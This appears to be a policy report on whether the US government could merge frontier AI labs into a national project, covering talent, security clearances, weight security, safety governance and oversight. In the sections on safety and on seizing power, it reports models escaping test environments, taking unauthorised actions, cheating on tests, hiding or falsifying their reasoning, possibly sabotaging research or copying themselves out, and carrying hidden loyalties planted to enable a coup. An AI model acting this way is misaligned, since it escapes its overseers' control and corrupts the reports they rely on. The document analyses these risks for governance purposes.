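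Most of the best AI researchers in the United States came from other countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, an older study, found that 70 per cent of leading researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated. These studies count authors of academic papers, many of them professors, so they are only a rough guide to the frontier labs. But in an interview for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a senior researcher at one lab put the foreign-born share there at "well over 50%". Some of these researchers have become American citizens,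 so a citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than the figures suggest.

Most researchers who came to America from China have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 in their sample who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did in 2025, while ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best models that anyone can download. Replacements may also be harder to find, because more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the sampled researchers in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022.

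### Matching company pay

Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. OpenAI's share awards alone reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The government could afford to match all but the most extreme offers, since paying 5,000 people $1.5 million each would cost $7.5 billion a year, about 3 per cent of an Apollo-sized budget. The obstacles are pay law and the political difficulty of paying public employees several times the president's salary.

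Congress has let some agencies exceed the normal federal pay limits. When the Department of Homeland Security started a special pay scheme for cybersecurity specialists in 2021, it could offer up to about $332,000 in exceptional cases. That would not attract many frontier researchers, so Congress would have to allow much higher pay.

A contractor could employ the staff instead, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. Contractors decide what to pay their staff, although on many contracts the government reimburses no more than about $670,000 a year per employee. Agencies can exempt scientists and engineers from this cap.

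The simplest arrangement would leave researchers at their companies, with their shares, while the government directed their work by contract. This would avoid mass recruitment, but a company that keeps its staff can still refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did. Shares also make a full takeover harder. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public. A state that bought the companies would have to replace the hope of future gains with something else, such as large retention bonuses.

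### Would they move?

According to Axios, researchers care not only about money but also about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A national project could offer more computing power than any company, but probably less freedom. Even companies that offer money, titles and chips have trouble keeping people. Four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year, and several of Meta's expensive recruits soon went elsewhere.

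The best evidence that a whole lab might move comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. A project that won over a lab's leaders might therefore recruit most of its staff too. But staff might be less willing to join a project that required them to submit to surveillance or give up foreign travel, which Microsoft did not.

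Protests over military work suggest that many researchers would object but few would resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The company was less accommodating in 2024, when it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Each protest was about one contract among many, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would react if their whole employer became a weapons programme.

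If the state had a monopoly on large training runs, researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced models in the country would have to join the national project. Some would do so, while others would leave for Britain, France or China, which might be easier for those who had already moved countries once.

### Eight months for a clearance

Secret work requires a security clearance, for which investigators check a person's history, finances and foreign contacts. In 2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. An initial Secret clearance took 197 days. The government's Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gives 205 days for Top Secret, a figure that excludes the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, the audit office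 of Congress, does not consider the government's timeliness data reliable enough for proper oversight.

If researchers could not work while being vetted, the delay would use up nearly all of the nine months that merging the five leading labs would gain. But many could start sooner. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted for government work begin after a quick preliminary check. This figure covers all kinds of posts and is based on replies from about half of the agencies, so it may be too high for the most secret work. Another 5,000 cases would add only about 3 per cent to the 152,000 investigations already pending, so the number of new cases would not be a problem.

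A determined government can also override its own security vetting. In July 1943 Groves ordered security officers to clear Oppenheimer at once, despite what they knew about his communist friends and relatives.

Recruiting foreign citizens is harder because they cannot normally hold a security clearance. They can receive a limited access authorisation, but only up to the Secret level. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends expanding this scheme and building a faster, more thorough vetting process. The Manhattan Project was more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 while he was still an Italian citizen.

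### Five levels of security

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from the 2024 RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined its five levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
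| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

A national project would need SL5, because China would treat its weights as a top-priority target. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker they have in mind as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft standard, which they wrote with help from security staff at AI companies, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare:

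- **Buildings.** The weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The rooms meet the standards for American intelligence facilities, with no windows, no wireless devices and shielding against stray radio signals. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.
- **Hardware.** AI chips keep the weights encrypted except inside the chip itself, and run only approved code. Chips on sale in 2026 did not fully meet these requirements, and manufacturers need years to add such features.
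- **Staff.** Everyone goes through vetting, repeated every 13 to 18 months. People with more access must report foreign contacts and travel, and those closest to the weights accept limits on what they do after leaving.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough on their own, since they lack the government's records and legal powers. The government could do the vetting for them without taking them over.

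The draft also conflicts with the plan to pool chips where they already are. It requires each store of weights to stay within one facility, and any large transfer between facilities to be made on encrypted physical media. That might rule out a training run as large as Berg and Ho projected, which would need constant data exchange between many sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. The government might have to accept weaker security, train a smaller model or wait for a single site large enough for the run.

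### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A developer can lock model weights in one place because they are files, but researchers carry training methods in their heads, which makes the methods harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's five security levels to such methods after consulting specialists through a workshop, worksheets and interviews. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who give away secrets by accident in conversation or at conferences.

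Stealing methods could help a rival as much as a large increase in compute. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing the last 14 months of American methods would help a rival that had none of them as much as multiplying its compute by 3.5. Merging the five leading labs would give the United States the same increase. The comparison is rough, since the rival might already have discovered some of the methods itself, but it suggests that a project with poor security could lose everything it had gained by merging.

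Stopping such thefts would restrict researchers' lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level includes strict rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships, reviews of publications and screening when staff leave work. The fifth adds a ban on remote work, on-site housing, and a rule that nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive research groups. The specialists disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks.

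### Where developers stand

Thiergart noted in the talk *Security* that no developer publishes its security level. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already take the measures in the first two levels for protecting methods, and could reach the third while still working like ordinary companies. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes SL5 the goal of a national programme.

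The most alarming account is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers.

They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Former employees described managers who put speed ahead of security and left serious flaws open for months. Data centres depended on Chinese parts that would take years to replace. The former soldiers thought a very cheap attack could close a $2 billion site for at least six months, though simple additions would block some versions.

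Readers cannot check much of this. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, the published text has many redactions, and the claim about Chinese penetration is a judgement by former officials, not a documented finding. Public cases do support the general worry. In 2024, for example, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. But poor security in 2025 does not prove that a state project would do better, since foreign spies have also stolen secrets from the American government.

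### The spies at Los Alamos

Los Alamos failed to keep the bomb secret even though it fenced the site, censored mail and barred staff from telling their families what they did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, arrived in August 1944 with a group of British scientists. Britain had vetted him, and Groves relied on its assurance. Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of that bomb.

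Stricter rules might have limited the damage. Groves wanted scientists to know only what their jobs required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow a regular meeting where they discussed the whole laboratory's problems. Even under Groves's rule, Fuchs would have known a great deal, because he worked on implosion.

The case is also a reason not to judge loyalty by birthplace. Historians have identified three other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, all born in the United States. Officials told the Harrises that China pressures researchers through relatives at home, so a project would have reason to ask about family ties. But excluding everyone with a Chinese background could deprive the project of about a quarter of the best researchers.

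### What secrecy costs

Researchers who cannot talk to one another repeat each other's mistakes and miss useful combinations of ideas. At Los Alamos, drafted soldiers with technical training ran the calculating machines, at first without knowing what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb. Secrecy was probably not the only reason for the slow start, since the group also improved its methods.

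A simple calculation shows when secrecy is worth its cost. Let *c* be the share of its speed that a project loses to security, and *q* the speed of a rival working without stolen secrets, as a share of the project's full speed. If nothing leaks, the project's lead changes each year by:

(1 − *c*) − *q* years

Suppose a rival that steals nothing can manage 70 per cent of the project's full speed. If security slows the project by 20 per cent, the project's lead grows by about five weeks a year. If security slows it by 40 per cent, the lead shrinks by about five weeks a year. If everything leaks, the lead stays at however long the rival needs to copy. Nobody has measured *c* or *q* for AI. China's best developers were close behind the American ones in 2026, which suggests that *q* is high unless much of their progress came from stolen or copied work. The Harrises also warn that too much security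 could make America fall behind, and propose investing in tools that make secure research less cumbersome.

Secrecy would also end most publication. Frontier companies already keep many methods to themselves, so less would be lost than ten years earlier. But outside researchers can still test the models that companies release and report faults that the developers missed. They could not do this with a model on an isolated network, which critics could see only with the project's permission.

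### AI systems as staff

By late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading labs' code, which reduces the number of engineers a project would have to recruit. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs on their own), measured by price, was doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last, because it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, and higher spending does not show how many people the agents could replace. Axios reports that some researchers already expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

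For now, AI agents are probably better substitutes for engineers than for the few people who decide which experiments to run. Those people become more valuable as long as each can direct a large amount of automated work. A government that waited until AI could do their jobs too would need to recruit and vet far fewer people. By then, however, much of a company's research ability would be in its models' weights, and a thief who copied the weights would get that ability as well.

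AI staff also create new ways for secrets to leak. An agent that can read a lab's whole codebase may reveal one group's work to another, which defeats the purpose of keeping the groups apart. From the fourth level upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would therefore ban coding assistants that run on outside computers, so a project would have to run its own inside the secure network. An AI might also sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers. Thiergart and colleagues count this as an insider threat, but the first version of their standard has no measures designed specifically against it.

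## Keeping the project safe and under lawful control

Guards and vetting can keep spies away from a project's models, but they don't make the models follow instructions or stop the people in charge from misusing them. Centralising development could reduce or increase either risk. Researchers call getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intended "alignment", and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems more capable than people.

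### Whether one project would be more careful

The main safety argument for a single project is that no domestic rival could overtake it while it ran tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A national project could apply one set of limits to every frontier model in the country.

Having fewer projects might also lower the risk of an accident. Suppose each of five companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of disastrously losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent, so a single project could be four times as dangerous as any one company and still leave the country safer. But the companies train their models in similar ways, so the same flaw might affect them all. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, the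 risk would be 5 per cent with or without a merger.

A project that a government started to beat China would still have a rival, one that officials feared more than any company. That fear can persist after the evidence no longer supports it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German progress had made their work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants to separate the analysts who track China from the people building the models.

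A secret project would also lose its outside critics. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In a secret project, officials could classify incidents like these, and outsiders would be unable to ask what had gone wrong.

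Companies can also slow down despite having rivals. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Delaying a release sets a company back less than halting research, but the delay counts against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. Barnett and Scher list central control of safeguards as an advantage of a national project, yet they rate the risk of losing control as equally high for a national project and for lightly regulated companies.

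### What a project would inherit

A government that merged the leading labs would take over their unsolved safety problems. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described these problems to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

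Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for passing tests. More capable models are also better at cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety limits. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning models wrote out before answering. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version that will satisfy whoever is checking.

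The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the most senior staff were the most concerned, and that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Public ownership could remove the commercial pressure, but the fear would remain as long as China had its own programme.

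Keeping the models secret would not solve the problem either, because a model that writes the software for its successor can do damage without being released to the public. Anthropic's staff used an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A national project would probably use its best models in the same way.

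### Seven safety measures and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a central project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. The table lists the seven measures and who would have to enforce them.

| Measure | What it involves | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Project managers; the National Security Agency could run emergency alerts; Congress would have to protect whistleblowers |
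| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run for a short time | A duty officer, then the board; the president could also order a halt |
| Expert board | Civilian experts approve or refuse larger training runs and new uses of a model inside the project | Congress would create the board, the president would nominate members and the Senate would confirm them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check that staff follow the rules; a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | A special inspector general and the board |
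| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts track China's progress and plan for stolen weights, threats of war or an attempted coup | An office in the Defense Department, separate from the developers |
| Treaty verification | Engineers develop ways to prove that a country has stopped training | An Energy Department laboratory, with Nvidia under contract |
| Limits on automated research | The project caps how far AI may speed up its own development | The board |

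Anyone who noticed a danger would be able to start the process of pausing a run. Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to escape its test environment. The engineer tells the duty officer, who can approve the pause alone. The officer has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model cannot talk the officer out of stopping the run. Within an hour, the engineer has to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team. If the threat is credible, it goes to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. A spy could abuse the procedure to delay the project, but only for about an hour without senior support.

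The board would also have to approve each model before pre-training, after pre-training, before anyone used it inside the project, and before it got access to more systems. Each time, the developers would present a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that going ahead was acceptably safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, similarly requires designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

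Nobody can yet write such a case for an AI much more capable than those of 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The pause is the hardest part of the plan to believe, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stay ahead of China would be under great pressure to lower the standard of proof. The board would also be judging test results that the models might have learned to manipulate.

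The board's independence would depend on the president. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its decisions to be binding, as the NRC's are, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. Inspectors general are no more secure, since Trump had removed about 17 of them that January. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) asks how watchdogs can stay independent while the Supreme Court is giving presidents more control over the executive branch. A law could require the president to give Congress reasons for a dismissal, or it could halt large training runs whenever the board had too few members to vote. The second rule would be harder to get around, because firing the board would halt the project's large training runs.

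A more practical difficulty in enforcing the limit on automated research is the time needed for human review. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the results. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A project that capped the speed-up might fall behind a rival that did not. If it let AI do the reviewing instead, it would have to trust the systems it was checking.

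### How someone could use a project to seize power

A perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take over even an established democracy. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Several South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024.
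2. AI that outperformed human experts and could control robots would be able to do these people's jobs. A leader would no longer have to persuade them.
3. Leaders could make the AI loyal to themselves. A president might openly insist that military systems obey the commander-in-chief. The head of a project might secretly order obedient AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors.
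4. A few people might keep the best models for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves, so nobody else could detect the hidden loyalties or defend against an attack.
5. The leader could then command or hack military robots, build weapons in secret, or use superior political advice to wear down courts and elections. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

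A single project would make the third and fourth steps easier. Outside auditors would know less than the project about how to hide loyalties in an AI, and any AI the project lent them might have the same hidden loyalty. The armed forces would get all their AI from one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all of it. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else.

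The argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025. The military versions also require armed forces to let machines do much of their fighting, though the slower route through courts and elections does not. In 2025, researchers could train models to conceal their aims, but only crudely, and others could easily detect the concealment. O'Keefe and colleagues think that existing systems could already cause much of this harm. Officials who refused orders or talked to the press exposed many past abuses, including the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. An AI that followed every order and kept every secret would not expose such abuses, and it might act before a judge could stop it.

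### Whether companies would be safer

The obvious reply is that private companies could do the same with less accountability. Forethought largely agrees, and considers the leaders of AI projects, public or private, the people most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's staff with AI, builds an industrial empire, and orders it to make drones when the government tries to break up the company. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and Congress has no routine say in what a company trains. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of technology companies already hold this kind of power.

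This would be a strong reason to prefer a project if one company were far ahead of all the others. It is weaker while five frontier labs can examine one another's products and the government can prosecute any of them. If the president ran the only project, one person would direct the most capable AI, the armed forces and the federal prosecutors. Forethought argued in its earlier comparison of one project with several that the government could write competition and outside checks into a single project's rules but could also change those rules, whereas companies have to compete to survive.

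Competition does little to stop the government itself from misusing AI. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's refusal did at least start a public argument and two lawsuits, but a government that owned the model would not have needed a company's agreement.

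### Which checks would survive secrecy and haste

Congress faced a similar problem in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for that law because they did not want the Army to keep control. The commission's record is the best available test of the remedies that people now propose for AI, but the comparison is limited because AI, unlike a bomb, might be able to replace the officials who guard it.

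Forethought wants legislators and courts, as well as the executive, to oversee any central project. In the US, the three branches could not share a board with a veto. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of members of Congress that could overrule decisions about Washington's airports, because Congress may not exercise executive power. Congress would have to give the veto to an expert board and oversee that board through its committees.

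The Atomic Energy Commission shows how little such a board can do without a veto. After the first Soviet test in 1949, its scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners opposed it by three votes to two. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The commission also lost custody of most finished bombs. Truman sent nine to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The transfers were legal because the law let the president order them. An AI law with a similar exception for emergencies would probably fail in the same way.

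Congressional oversight worked better under secrecy. The 1946 act required the commission to keep a joint committee of both houses "fully and currently informed", and its members could see secret material. In 1960 some of them toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons very lightly guarded. Their warnings helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for the weapons in 1962. But the committee did not guard against haste. An earlier chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, had pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Legislators who learned how close China was might likewise urge an AI project to hurry.

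Courts fared worse because they depended on what the government told them. In 1947 the commission told staff to keep documents on human radiation experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Sheep farmers who blamed nuclear tests for the deaths of their animals lost their case in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case concluded that the government had deceived his court, although an appeals court overturned that finding. For AI, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes automatic logs of everything officials ask models to do, with software that alerts a court or committee to suspicious requests. Judges would then depend less on what officials chose to disclose. Some models have learned to disguise their reasoning, so the logs would have to record requests and actions as well as reasoning.

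Published rules on what models will do for officials could work faster than any committee. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives complained in June 2026 that the government was deciding case by case who could use frontier models. Rules could also cover the government's own use, and might require models to refuse illegal orders, attempts to insert hidden loyalties, and work for one party's benefit. Developers would train the models to follow these rules, so a refusal would not depend on an official's courage. It would be hard to decide what a model should do when the president and a court disagreed about the law, and a model that refused too often could be useless in a war.

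The people who train a model can also train the rules out of it. One defence is to calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and to leave copies of the code with Congress and a court. Inspectors could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the project was running the approved model, which would suit a secret programme. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty built into the model from the start, or an unapproved copy running elsewhere, so inspectors would still need access to the training records and the data centres.

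Allies could hold a veto over how the project used its models, which would give them more control than the American-led partnership that Belfield favours. The atomic precedent is discouraging. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Few members of Congress knew of this secret agreement when they passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. A public treaty would be harder to overlook, but allies would also need something physical to withhold, such as part of the key needed to decrypt the model weights.

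A fixed end date can be enforced without secret information, because everyone can see when it arrives. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes such "sunset clauses" for the authority that institutions give to AI systems, along with independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no end date, so the state monopoly lasted until Congress chose to loosen it. The Defense Production Act does expire, but Congress has kept renewing it, so a date alone may only lead to regular votes to continue. A deadline would have more force if the law specified in advance who would receive the weights and chips when the project closed. Even then, a five-year deadline would do little to constrain a project that had built a decisive weapon by its third year.

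## Judging how far governments have gone

By December 2026 the American government had much more say over frontier AI than a year earlier, but it was not running a national project. Officials tested companies' models, delayed some releases and discussed taking shares in the companies. The companies still chose what to train, on chips they owned or rented. China has stronger powers over its developers, but it had not visibly merged them either.

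### Signs of a national project

A government can easily announce a task force, so the announcement is poor evidence of what it intends. The table lists five signs that would be more convincing and the ordinary measures that people might mistake for them.

| Sign | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated by order | Officials send a large share of the country's AI chips to one programme | Export controls, or faster permits for data centres |
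| Training runs licensed or merged | Companies need permission for a large run, or carry one out together under a public director | Government tests of a finished model |
| Staff cleared in bulk | Thousands of researchers apply for security clearances | A small team gets clearances for a military contract |
| Weights in state custody | The state holds a leading model and decides who may use it | A company installs a copy on a military network |
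| A budget in the hundreds of billions | The state spends at least $100 billion a year, mostly on compute | A president announces private investment |

Government control of chips and training matters most, because without it AI development isn't consolidated. A government could give thousands of researchers security clearances or spend heavily on AI and still leave the companies separate.

Some of these signs would be much easier to hide than others. If officials took a large share of the country's chips, cloud customers would lose service and listed companies would have to explain the loss to investors. A peacetime budget of $128 billion a year, equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, would also be hard to conceal. But officials could privately tell a few chief executives not to start a training run without permission. The lack of public evidence is therefore a good reason to think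 that no government has seized chips on that scale, but a weaker reason to think that none has secretly restricted training.

A government setting up a national project would probably start security clearances early. An initial Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so having everyone vetted by the end of 2027 would mean starting by that spring. Several thousand extra cases would be hard to see in national statistics, but the researchers would know they were being vetted.

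### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that officials have most directly compared to the Manhattan Project. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. If all the money went to those projects, they would get an average of about $18 million each.

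The mission applies AI to scientific problems, such as fusion energy and new materials, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. Some teams may train specialised scientific models, but the mission isn't meant to build a general model ahead of OpenAI's or Google's. Companies that take part can keep their chips, weights and customers. The money is also spread over 278 projects, which is close to the opposite of consolidation.

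The sums are far too small for a frontier project. At the New Carlisle data centre's price of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $5 billion would buy 100,000, or 6 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Solstice, a supercomputer announced in 2025 for the department's Argonne laboratory in Illinois, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, or about an eighth of OpenAI's total.

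The mission could still make a later project easier to start. The department's laboratories have guarded sites, staff with security clearances and long experience with classified computing, and their scientists are now learning to work with the AI companies. This is evidence about Washington's ability to run a project, not its desire for one.

### Reviews before release

The Commerce Department tests new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such tests in 2024, when the centre had another name. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give the testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, so officials can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

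An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for early access. That August, the White House called the leading companies to a meeting to settle how the system would work, but it kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president to publish them. By October the department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

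The events of June show that companies' cooperation was not entirely voluntary. The government ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models, including Fable 5, away from foreign nationals, and the company suspended access to them. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government lifted the curbs on Anthropic on 30 June, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department can impose without a new law.

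Officials have also stopped models without announcing it. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slowed them down. VandeHei wrote that this was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

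If that is right, Washington is already close to licensing the release of models. Licensing their training would go much further. By the time officials test a finished model, the company has already done the research and used the compute, and it can keep using the model internally even if it is not allowed to sell it. But control over sales gives officials some influence over training, because a company that cannot sell its best model will find it harder to pay for the next one.

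Export controls could also restrict which of a company's employees can work on a model. More than half of the researchers at some labs may be foreign-born, and many are probably not yet citizens or permanent residents. An order barring foreign employees from working on a model could halt much of a lab's research within days. Export controls are therefore a strong way to stop a company, but they would not help a government get the same researchers to work for it.

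### Talks about public shareholdings

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that the government was considering stakes in the leading AI companies. He said the American public could become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government take 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics.

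The Financial Times reported in July that the stake under discussion was 5 per cent, and that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give the same. The White House had not discussed a stake with Anthropic, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion, or a little over $500 for each American household. A stake that size with ordinary voting rights would give the government almost no control over what OpenAI trained. The talks were mostly about sharing the industry's wealth and, for OpenAI, about good relations with an administration that could delay its products.

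The government has taken small stakes in other technology companies without directing their research. In May the Commerce Department agreed to grant about $2 billion to nine companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares. Its stake in one of them, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, would reportedly be about 1 per cent. The 50 per cent stake Sanders proposes would give the government half the votes, enough to block any decision and appoint much of the board. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain separate companies, each with its own chips and staff, unless the government used its votes to merge them.

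### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they promised for frontier models:

1. Developers monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not break into other systems.
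2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

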